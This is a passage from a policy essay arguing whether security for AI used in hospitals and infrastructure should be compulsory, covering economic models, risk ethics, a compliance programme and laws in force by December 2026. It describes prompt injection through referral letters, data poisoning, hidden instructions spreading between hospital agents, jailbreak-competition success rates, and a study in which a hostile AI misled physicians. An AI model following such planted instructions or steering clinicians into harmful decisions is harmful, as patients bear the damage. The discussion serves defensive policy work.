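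The dollar figures are illustrative. The model covers a single period and a firm that cares only about average costs, and it assumes that attackers do not respond to better defences. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for public assets or catastrophic losses, which are the main concern with critical uses. But they showed that the best level of spending rises with the size of the loss under a wide range of assumptions, so a firm that ignores other people's losses will generally spend too little on protection.

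The gap can be even wider for very weak systems. Gordon and Loeb also tried the function *S*(*z*) = *v*^(α*z* + 1), which makes highly vulnerable systems expensive to protect. With the same α, if a system has an 80% chance of being breached without security spending and a breach would cost its owner $400,000, the first dollar spent on security saves the owner only about 71 cents, so the owner is better off spending nothing. If a breach would also cost outsiders $3.6 million, the best amount to spend, counting both losses, is about $880,000, which cuts the risk to 11%.

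Low spending does not by itself show that a firm is neglecting security. Gordon and Loeb proved, for both types of function they used to relate security spending to the probability of a breach, that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Companies may therefore be making sensible decisions even if a survey shows that they lose more to attacks than they spend on preventing them.

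The externality argument supports compulsory security where outsiders bear much of the loss. Publishing the 7.1% figure would not change who bears the loss, and the patients at risk may have no way to act on it. Making the firm liable for the whole $100 million could have the same effect as a security rule, if the firm could pay.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Even a hospital willing to pay for a secure product may struggle to find one. Anderson explains why with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, which has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

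A hospital choosing an AI note-taking tool is in a similar position. During a month's trial it can see how fast the tool works, how well it writes and how much typing it saves, but not whether the developer checked the training data for poisoned documents or how the tool would respond to a hidden instruction that nobody tried. A developer that moves money from security to speed may therefore win more customers. Anderson adds that an early entrant can hold a software market for years, so it is often rational to release a product first and fix its security later.

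Developers publish the results of attack tests, which give AI buyers some information. But a single model's results can differ greatly between tasks, so a hospital would need to know which test was closest to its use and whether its version of the product had the same safeguards as the one tested.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's example does not fit security, because sellers know as little as buyers. It cites research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The objection partly applies to AI. Contestants in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition found successful attacks at a steady rate, so developers did not know all their models' weaknesses. However, a developer does know which data it screened, which tests its model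 failed and which safeguards it left out to save money.

If developers' own knowledge is also incomplete, making them publish what they know will not be enough. Somebody has to test the products, and it matters who pays for the tests. Under the US government's old Orange Book scheme, according to Anderson, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later European and international schemes, the seller chose and paid a commercial laboratory, so sellers had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the system unsatisfactory in all of them. A certificate could hurt the customer in court, because a judge might be less willing to order the seller to hand over its technical documents.

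Buyers who cannot inspect a system's security can rely partly on the company's reputation, but only if users notice failures and know whom to blame. This works fairly well for outages, which thousands of people report within minutes, but badly for manipulation. In the experiment on 225 physicians, most of those whom the hostile AI led into harmful decisions reported nothing odd about it. Developers may therefore have a stronger commercial reason to keep a system running than to stop attackers from secretly corrupting its advice.

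Contracts can help too. A hospital could require its supplier to report attacks promptly, announce changes to the model and allow security tests. But the hospital still needs the skill to check whether the supplier complies, and a patient cannot enforce a contract between the two.

Large buyers can more easily afford to test an AI system's security. If a thorough test costs $200,000, a group of 50 hospitals pays $4,000 per hospital, while an independent hospital pays the full amount. Small hospitals also benefit when a large customer persuades the developer to fix the model for everyone, but not when that customer only adds safeguards to its own network.

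This argument mainly supports compulsory disclosure. If independent testers published comparable results, buyers could favor more secure products, and 50 hospitals would not each have to pay for the same test. The argument does not show that the law should also ban weaker products, because an informed buyer who bears the loss can decide whether better security is worth the price. Disclosure helps much less when a patient cannot choose the product.

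### When security depends on other organisations

An organisation can protect its own AI and still be harmed by an attack that began elsewhere. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) developed this argument in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airline baggage. An airline that screens every bag its passengers check in may still load a bomb from another airline's connecting flight. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and then London Heathrow, neither of which inspected it.

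Hospitals could face the same problem if their AI agents read referral letters and messages from one another. An attacker might plant a hidden instruction at a poorly protected hospital, whose agent would then pass it to a partner hospital in an ordinary message. The table applies Kunreuther and Heal's numbers to two such hospitals and shows each one's expected cost in thousands of dollars.

| | Hospital B protects | Hospital B does not |
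|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A protects** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **Hospital A does not** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

Protection costs $185,000. A hospital without it has a 20% chance of suffering a $1 million attack that starts on its own systems, for an expected loss of $200,000. If its partner is unprotected, the hospital also faces a 10% chance of an attack spreading from the partner, which its own protection cannot stop. If neither hospital protects itself, each has an expected loss of $200,000 + (0.8 × $100,000) = $280,000, assuming a second attack adds no damage.

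If hospital B protects its systems, hospital A should too, because protection would lower A's expected cost from $200,000 to $185,000. If B does not, A should not either, because protection would raise A's expected cost from $280,000 to $285,000. Both hospitals may therefore stay unprotected, although each would save an expected $95,000 if both protected their systems.

At these prices, each hospital would pay for protection if it were confident that the other would, so they need reassurance more than compulsion. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline trade association could provide that confidence by requiring members to screen bags and letting them refuse bags from airlines that don't. Hospitals could similarly refuse automated messages from partners without adequate protection, although they could hardly refuse an emergency patient's records.

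A large organisation that protects its own AI agents might also lead others to protect theirs. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, worked out when a change by some firms leads the others to follow. If a national health service protected its agents, protection would become more worthwhile for every hospital that exchanges messages with it. Large buyers might therefore achieve more this way than by negotiating better contracts for themselves.

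If protection costs $240,000, reassurance no longer works. Two protected hospitals would pay $240,000 each, which is less than the $280,000 each would pay if neither were protected. But if one hospital dropped its protection while the other kept it, the one that dropped it would pay only $200,000. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each hospital has a reason to drop protection whatever the other does, so a promise to keep it would need some penalty behind it.

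Larger networks make the problem worse. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of computer networks, one infected machine can infect all the others. If nobody else protects their systems, a hospital with one partner should pay up to $180,000 for protection. That falls to about $77,000 with nine partners and about $1,100 with 49, because an attack will almost certainly reach the hospital through one of them. The effect is much milder in the airline model, because a bomb can explode only once. Hidden instructions that agents pass on to one another would behave more like a computer virus.

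These calculations apply only if attacks can spread between organisations. Two hospitals that use the same model but never exchange data cannot infect each other, although a fault at their shared supplier could still affect both. Attackers may also respond to good protection by choosing an easier target. One hospital's security would then increase the danger to its neighbours, and hospitals might spend too much on security as each tried to be harder to attack than the others.

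Disclosure and an industry agreement may therefore be enough where every organisation would protect itself if the others did. The case for a legal requirement on these grounds is stronger where each would save money by dropping out of such an agreement, or where the network is too large for its members to check on one another.

### What organisations do voluntarily

Developers already do a good deal of security work. Several AI companies helped run Gray Swan's competition. Anthropic took part in the research on data poisoning and built safeguards that, in testing, stopped nearly all attacks on its browser agent. Commercial pressure and the prospect of regulation may both have encouraged this work, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

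However, the results vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 times as many. If half of all hospital agents used Claude and half used Gemini, and attackers tried both equally often, about 94% of the successful attacks would be against Gemini. If a legal minimum for security brought Gemini's rate down to 2%, the overall rate would fall by 72%, from 4.5% to 1.25%, with no change to Claude.

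These figures show how much a minimum standard could achieve even when the leading companies already exceed it. They don't describe the current market, because newer versions have since replaced both models, and they don't show whether the weaker result came from less effort or a harder technical problem.

Evidence about deployers is also mixed. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI have checked it after installation, but testing a model's accuracy on ordinary patients does not show whether somebody can manipulate it.

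Unapproved AI use was common at the Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, and one interviewee had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. This is evidence that internal policies often fail to control AI use. But these operators already had legal duties to manage security risks, so it is also evidence that a general legal duty can fail to control it.

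Egan, Michaels and Withers found in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, that AI companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government already faced obstacles. They expect these commitments to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open, and argue that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage national security risks.

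Egan and colleagues recommend stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, ready for use if the voluntary approach proves inadequate. They do not conclude that the government should impose broad security rules, and they warn that heavy regulation could hold back useful innovation. Their main concerns are dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, so their findings apply only indirectly to a hospital's choice of software.

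Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI should not depend solely on companies' voluntary measures. In Justice's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, one of the group's analysts says the private sector alone cannot protect AI from attacks on a whole sector. But a company's inability to protect itself is a different problem from a lack of incentive to do so. Ordering a small water company to resist a foreign intelligence service would achieve little, while government warnings and technical help might achieve much more.

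None of this evidence compares similar organisations with and without a legal duty, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from weak incentives. It does suggest that the fourth premise is too broad if it means every organisation neglects AI security. A more defensible version is that incentives vary, and some organisations responsible for critical uses will do too little to secure them.

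### Risks that people did not choose

Even a firm that counted everyone's losses would leave some risk. In the Gordon–Loeb example, it would spend $2.14 million and accept a 2.2% chance that the attack succeeds. That choice minimises the total cost, but patients could reasonably question the firm's right to make it for them.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example in which minimising expected deaths is not obviously the right choice. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. Sending in the only available repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, or 0.9 expected deaths. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to place so much of the danger on one man.

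He starts instead from people's right not to have others put their health or property at risk, and asks when that right can be overridden. Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work, because any resident of a town could stop the others from driving or burning coal for heat. But if a larger benefit to anyone at all were enough to override the right, a company could endanger one group merely to enrich another.

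Hansson argues that nobody should have to bear a risk unless it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People can exchange risks under such a system. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while somebody else lives near the factory that makes the things you use. The system must also share its benefits fairly, so a group that does the most dangerous work must be more than slightly better off than it would be outside society.

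Many medical uses of AI could meet this test, since a patient who might be harmed if somebody tampers with a scan reader might also have a tumour found by it. The robotaxi case is harder, because the person in the delayed ambulance may never use the service. The robotaxi operator could reply that everyone benefits from AI somewhere, just as everyone benefits from some factory. That reply exposes a weakness in the rule, which leaves open how broadly to define the system and how to measure a fair share. Hansson describes the rule as preliminary.

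Under contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whether an action is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule that permits it. Contractualists compare individuals' objections instead of adding up gains and losses across a population. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that they disagree about when to judge those objections.

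An AI system might make electricity slightly cheaper but give each of ten million residents a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of dying in a blackout caused by tampering. On the *ex ante* view, which judges the risk beforehand, each resident has only a weak objection because their own danger is tiny. On the *ex post* view, the relevant objection is that of somebody who eventually dies. About ten deaths are likely, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. Death matters more to the person who dies than slightly cheaper electricity does to anyone else, so that person could reject the system.

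The *ex post* view seems far too strict, because it would also ban commercial flights if falling debris were likely to injure somebody eventually. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) illustrates a problem with the *ex ante* view by imagining a vaccine that will certainly fail to protect 1,000 of a million children because of a genetic trait. An alternative vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. The *ex ante* view forbids the first vaccine if doctors know which children have the trait, but permits it if a computer fault has erased their names, because each child then appears to have only a small chance of dying.

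Rüger finds this distinction implausible, since the same number of children will die either way. By the same reasoning, if a developer has good reason to think its AI system will fail some group of patients, not knowing who they are does not make the risk much easier to justify. This is a reason to require testing before the system goes into use.

Endörfer describes a compromise from fellow philosopher Rahul Kumar, who would permit air travel if rules require airlines to take proper care and anyone hurt has a claim to compensation. Applied to critical uses of AI, the first condition comes close to a direct argument for compulsory security, because it would let an organisation create the risk only if it meets a standard set by others.

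Endörfer doubts that the *ex ante* view can justify adequate compensation. On that view, a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million injury is worth about $1 beforehand. Paying every resident $1 would therefore settle the objection, and a farmer who later lost an arm to falling debris would be owed nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that people should be compensated for the harm they actually suffer.

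Compensation after an attack on AI may often be impossible because victims cannot tell whether the attack harmed them. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people become ill, but ten of them would have become ill anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. If an attacker manipulated an AI that reads scans, patients whose tumours were missed could face the same uncertainty, since radiologists also miss tumours. Requiring hospitals to record the AI's recommendations would help identify some victims, but preventing the harm is more valuable when so few could prove a claim.

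Under these theories, when people cannot avoid a risk, the state owes them a minimum standard of care, a justification for any remaining risk and, where possible, compensation. Disclosure alone does not meet that obligation. A patient in an ambulance gains nothing from learning that the nearest hospital has poor AI security. Imposed risk is therefore a reason to make security compulsory even where a company has calculated its own costs correctly, although it does not determine how strict the rules should be.

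Delaying a useful AI system also imposes a risk that people did not choose. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If a security review delayed such a system by six months in a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, standard reading would miss about 70 cancers that AI-supported reading would have found.

Now suppose the review cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1%, and that an attack would hide half of the 640 cancers the programme finds in a year. The review would prevent an average of 3.2 missed cancers a year, so making up for the delay would take about 22 years. Even the *ex post* view gives no simple reason to wait here, because a woman who dies after standard reading misses her cancer has as strong an objection as one who dies after an attack hides hers. It is probably better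 to start using the AI with radiologists still checking the scans, and to require the remaining security work while it runs.

The result is the opposite for an agent that switches grid equipment by itself, which in this invented example has a yearly benefit of 10 and an expected yearly loss of 20. Delaying it by six months would give up a benefit of 5 and avoid an expected loss of 10, so the public would be better off waiting.

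## What compulsory security measures require

A workable security rule specifies a measure, the failure it should prevent and the evidence that somebody has carried out the measure. If a law only required hospitals to keep their AI "secure", staff would not know when they had done enough, and an inspector would not know what to ask for.

The compliance programme in Comiter's 2019 Belfer Center paper is an early model, with three stages. While planning a system, an organisation decides whether AI is suitable and reviews how it collects and shares data. While building and running it, the organisation protects the data and the model and watches for intruders. In the third stage, it prepares for attacks that succeed anyway by writing response plans and mapping which systems share components. The paper asked for reasonable efforts rather than perfect protection, and suggested that regulators could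 be more lenient after an attack if a company had assessed the risk in good faith.

Comiter wrote before AI agents were common, and his programme has little on what a system may do once it is running. Thapa and colleagues address this with *bounded deployment*, which means limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. They want this to be the default for actions in critical infrastructure that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible.

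The table combines the two approaches, in roughly the order in which a deployer would meet each measure.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much authority the AI gets | Staff give a vulnerable system work it should not do | A dated decision for each task, with a named owner |
| List models and suppliers | Nobody knows which systems a compromised part affects | A list that matches the network's actual traffic |
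| Protect data and models | Poisoning, theft or a swapped model file | Access records, and proof that the running model is the tested one |
| Test with simulated attacks | Weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss | Results for each task, including failures and repairs |
| Limit permissions and require approval | One bad output causes a large or irreversible harm | Current permissions, and the rate at which staff reject planted errors |
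| Monitor | Tampering continues unnoticed | Logs, and the time from a test alert to containment |
| Report incidents | Other organisations fall to the same attack | Reports filed, and near misses considered |
| Test the fallback | Work stops when the AI does | Results of a recent drill at a busy hour |
| Plan recovery | False information survives the repair | A rehearsed return to an earlier version, and a way to trace bad outputs |

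### Before a hospital switches the assistant on

If a hospital plans to buy an assistant that summarises records, reads referral letters and drafts medication orders, it should decide separately what the assistant may do in each task. The assistant might be allowed to summarise records freely and draft orders for a doctor to sign, but never to change the allergy list. Comiter also wanted organisations to assess their existing systems and take the most vulnerable ones offline until they were fixed.

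These limits are easier to set before the purchase, and Pendleton and colleagues also want safeguards early. Their proposals in *Load-Bearing*, addressed to US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, adapt established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems. Before signing the contract, the hospital could negotiate the right to test the assistant, keep its logs and be told about model changes.

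Pendleton and colleagues also believe that AI has enough momentum to absorb the burden of these safeguards. That is plausible for the few companies attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, but less obvious for a small hospital or water company, which would have to pay for many of the measures itself.

The inventory should record each model's version, where it runs, which sources it consults, who can change it and who can switch it off. Engineers call a detailed inventory of this kind an AI bill of materials. Comiter also wanted operators to be able to use such records to trace a compromised source to the systems that rely on it, which he called rapid shared vulnerability mapping. If somebody corrupts a drug database, for example, a hospital should be able to see at once that four of its twelve AI tools use it.

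An inspector should check the list against other evidence. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who found unapproved AI at nearly every operator they studied, warn that an organisation can appear compliant without having the records to show real oversight. Comparing the list with a week of network traffic would reveal some tools it omits, but not a chatbot that an employee uses on their own phone.

For data, Comiter proposed five questions:

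- How could an adversary have manipulated the data?
- Does an adversary know that somebody is collecting it?
- How did people prepare it?
- What errors might it contain?
- What is missing or underrepresented?

If the hospital planned to train the assistant further on old referral letters, the first question would be the most useful, because anyone who could send the hospital a letter could add to the training data.

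Comiter also wanted organisations to keep the data and models behind critical systems secret, so that attackers would not have a private copy to practise on. He acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is fair, which they often do by examining published data and models. He suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party carry out the audit.

Secrecy is less useful to a hospital that runs an open-weight model such as Qwen, but the hospital still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. It can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version it tested. This would not reveal a model that was poisoned before release, because its fingerprint would still be valid. Thapa and colleagues caution that such checks show where a component came from and whether it is intact,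 but not that it behaves safely.

Simulated attacks can find some of the remaining problems if testers use the hospital's own set-up and report each task separately. Suppose they try 20 attacks on each of 50 tasks, and only 12 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all against medication orders. The average success rate is low, at 1.2%, but the rate for medication orders is 60%, and the assistant would still pass a rule that limited only the average.

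Thapa and colleagues add that real attackers combine methods. A tester might plant a false dose in a referral letter, then phone the ward posing as a specialist to confirm it. The assistant and the doctor might each resist one of these tricks alone but fail when the two are combined. The hospital should repeat its tests after any significant change to the model, because the earlier results describe a version it no longer uses.

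### Limits on the working assistant

Permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. An assistant that can open only the current patient's record cannot leak half a million others, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. Thapa and colleagues suggest defining what an AI component may observe, recommend, change or physically operate, along with conditions it must never violate. For example, an ordinary program could block any order above the pharmacy's maximum dose. Because that program does not interpret language, persuasive wording in a letter cannot get an order past the limit. But the program would not catch a wrong dose within the permitted range.

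Human approval should be reserved for the actions that need it. If doctors have a little over two hours a day between them to approve 400 outputs, each output gets 20 seconds. If they only have to approve the 40 that can seriously harm a patient, each gets more than three minutes. The screen also has to show doctors the information they need to check an output. For a drafted order, Thapa and colleagues' criteria would mean showing where the dose came from, how uncertain the assistant is, which limits the order might break and what the doctor can do instead. A general explanation of how the model works would not help much at that moment.

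Monitoring covers both break-ins and attempts to work out an attack. Comiter's example of such an attempt is a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user could be a developer testing new software or an attacker trying out small alterations, and the operator needs a way to tell which. The hospital's logs should record what the assistant read, what it produced and what staff did with the result. The logs will contain patient information, so they need protection too.

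Thapa and colleagues argue that AI security research pays too much attention to detection accuracy. Their first criterion for critical infrastructure is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it. Suppose tampering causes a hospital's AI assistant to put errors into two medication drafts an hour. An alert appears after 20 minutes, and a nurse examines it 40 minutes later. Staff then wait five hours for a manager with the authority to switch the assistant off, and disconnecting it takes another ten minutes. By then it has produced about 12 bad drafts. Letting the senior nurse on duty switch it off would prevent ten of them, while an instant detector would prevent fewer than one.

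### When an attack succeeds

To warn other hospitals that use the same supplier, an incident report has to identify the model version, the source that carried the attack and the permissions the assistant had. Thapa and colleagues want organisations to preserve these as evidence, together with the prompts and outputs. A regulator also has to define what triggers a report. If only confirmed patient harm counts, a hospital that stops a hidden instruction in time does not have to report it, although its warning would be most useful while other hospitals are still exposed.

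Response plans have to cover work that the AI cannot do. Comiter gives the example of the video of the 2019 New Zealand mosque attack. Facebook's software automatically blocked 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company needed other methods for the remaining 300,000. For the hospital, the equivalent is a drill on a busy weekday in which staff draft orders without the assistant. The hospital should record how many urgent orders they complete on time, because a signed continuity plan doesn't show whether staff can carry it out.

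Recovery takes longer than restarting the software. The hospital has to return to a version from before the attack, which may be older than the latest backup, and then check what the manipulated assistant produced. Good logs help with this work as well as with detection. If the assistant wrote 300 notes a day for ten days, checking all 3,000 at five minutes each would take 250 hours. If staff can use the logs to identify the 150 notes that drew on the corrupted source, checking them would take 12.5 hours.

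Few hospitals would need all nine measures at full strength for a tool that only tidies up the wording of letters. Comiter expected regulators to adapt the programme to each industry and focus on unusually dangerous uses. For the assistant that drafts medication orders, the most valuable measures are probably the drill and the limits on its authority, because they reduce the harm from attacks that nobody predicted.

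### The law in December 2026

A European hospital would already have had to take some of these measures, but mostly under general cybersecurity law. The table separates rules for organisations that use AI from rules for those that develop it.

| Status | Organisations that use AI | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| In force | EU: NIS2, through national laws, and DORA for finance. UK: NIS Regulations. Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. US: rules for particular sectors | EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models. South Korea: AI Basic Act. California: frontier AI transparency law |
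| Adopted but not yet applicable | EU: AI Act duties on deployers of high-risk systems. US: incident reporting under a 2022 law | EU: AI Act cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems |
| Proposed | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | US: three proposals in Congress |
| Guidance or voluntary | International principles for AI in industrial control systems | US: Executive Order 14409 |

South Korea's Act also applies to companies that offer services built on other companies' AI, so its place in the table is a simplification.

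### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks more specifically than the other rules do. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, though it fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake.

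Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, translates the duty into evidence such as documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. An inspector would have to check which meaning of "robustness" a report uses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance to both deliberate attacks and accidental changes. Article 15 of the Act, however, covers errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A report on how a model handles blurred scans would not show how it handles scans altered to deceive it.

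Fraunhofer's guide applies Article 15 to both developers and deployers, but the Act makes the developer mainly responsible for designing the system to this standard. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which include following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping its logs for at least six months.

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start in August of that year, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products, until the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union dates the amending regulation 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

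- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, places critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a water company's safety software would come under the rules eight months before a hospital's AI-controlled medical device. The hospital's assistant might never come under them, if it counts as neither a high-risk product nor a listed use.

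Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The others were still in development, so a developer could not yet look up how much protection against data poisoning would be enough.

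Some of the Act already applied. Authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement in practice depends on whether each country has set up its authority. Developers and deployers must also help their staff understand AI. This may make a nurse more alert to strange advice, but it does not require the hospital to limit what the assistant can do.

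### Other rules on deployers

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, does more for the hospital in the meantime. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024. It covers hospitals, energy and water, among other sectors, and Article 21 requires risk analysis, incident handling, business continuity, access control and attention to suppliers' security. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The directive covers information systems in general, so it applies to an AI assistant but sets no AI-specific tests. A hospital could probably pass an inspection without ever testing whether its assistant follows hidden instructions.

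The EU's financial-resilience regulation, DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025 and comes closest to requiring the full list of measures. Banks and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Some larger firms must also undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. These rules cover a language model that is part of a bank's technology, but, like NIS2, they do not specifically mention attacks on the model itself.

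South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies offering high-impact AI to have a risk-management plan, human supervision and documentation of their safety measures. Developers of the most computationally intensive models must assess risks throughout each model's life and be able to respond to safety incidents. But the Act only weakly compels large companies, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

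Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations have applied to essential services since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend them to data centres and many IT service companies and require faster incident reporting. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues still described it as a proposal in 2026. Later regulations would set much of its detail, so not every duty would take effect as soon as the Bill passed.

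The risk-management programmes that Australia requires in 11 sectors must cover cyber threats, suppliers, personnel and physical hazards. The law is technology-neutral, so it already covers AI, but operators must work out what protecting a model involves. Thapa and colleagues consider this a common weakness. High-level principles list qualities such as robustness and oversight but do not specify when an operator should isolate a model, who decides or how to return to manual work.

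In the United States, security duties depend on the sector. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, and hospitals must protect electronic patient information under the HIPAA Security Rule. That rule covers an attacker who steals or alters records through an AI assistant, but it applies less well to an assistant that gives a doctor bad advice without altering the records. According to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, a 2024 presidential memorandum empowers the agencies responsible for each sector to define and enforce security requirements.

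A 2022 US law will require critical-infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, finishes the rule that sets out who must report and what they must report. That rule was still pending in December 2026, so designating AI as critical infrastructure by then would not have immediately required AI companies to report.

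Operators can also use voluntary guidance. Thapa and colleagues cite principles that several governments published in 2025 for integrating AI into industrial control systems, and a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, that sets baseline security requirements for AI. A regulator could make such guidance compulsory by writing it into licences or purchasing contracts. Comiter favoured using contracts for government suppliers and suggested that the US Justice Department make compliance a condition of grants to local police.

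### Duties on frontier developers

Other laws apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. Illinois's 2026 Act also makes protecting model weights one of developers' duties.

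Protecting a model's weights does not stop a referral letter from misleading the hospital's AI assistant. Duties on developers therefore cannot replace limits on what the hospital lets the assistant do.

In the United States, Congress was considering stronger measures than the voluntary cooperation in June's Executive Order 14409. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These proposals focus on what a model might do in the world, so a hospital could still give an approved model far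 too much authority over its medication system.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules sets a minimum amount of critical work that staff must be able to do without AI. NIS2 and DORA require continuity plans, but a hospital could write one that relies on radiologists who have not read a scan unaided for years. An inspector would need the results of a drill to discover this.

Outside finance, regulators lack a good way to see which essential services share an AI model. DORA's registers let supervisors look for banks that rely on the same supplier. No comparable register covers the AI used by hospitals, water companies and emergency services together, although one poisoned update to a shared model could affect all of them. Even in countries with stricter laws, most rules have regulators examine one operator at a time.

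Incident reporting is poorly suited to manipulation that is hard to notice. Under NIS2, an incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so a hospital could report a hidden instruction that nearly changed a dose. But the hospital has to notice the instruction first, and no rule sets a maximum time for detecting and containing a manipulated model.

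The AI Act may also miss many systems already in use. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that enters service before the new dates generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs a scan reader in 2027 could therefore run it for years without the developer having to meet Article 15. Comiter's programme would require the hospital to assess the scan reader anyway.

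## Whether compulsory security works and what it costs

A fair test of the fifth premise would compare similar hospitals, some with a legal duty to secure their AI and some without, and count the patients harmed in each group. Nobody can run that comparison yet, because the EU's duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest and South Korea's law is less than a year old. The available evidence comes from older security rules for card payments, personal data, computer networks, power grids and medical devices.

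### Card payments

Comiter modelled his compliance programme on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the big card companies run through a joint council. These companies expect every business that takes card payments to follow the standard's 12 groups of requirements, which include encryption, access control and regular security tests. The standard is not a law, but each shop's bank enforces it by contract, with reported penalties of $5,000 to $100,000 a month (Park and Hastings, 2025, *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*).

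Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) covers nearly 300 card-data breaches that the company investigated between 2010 and 2016. None of the organisations was fully compliant at the time. This finding may overstate how well compliance protects, because investigators arrive knowing that something failed, and a failed control often counts as non-compliance. Verizon also carries out compliance assessments, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as valuable. Two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, suffered massive breaches after qualified assessors had judged them compliant, according to Digital Transactions' *It’s Not Perfect, But PCI Helps Secure Card Data, Study Finds* (2009).

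The same article reports that 81% of breached organisations were non-compliant before the breach. This figure means little unless we know what share of all organisations were non-compliant. If half were, non-compliant organisations were about four times as likely to be breached as compliant ones. If 80% were, compliance made almost no difference.

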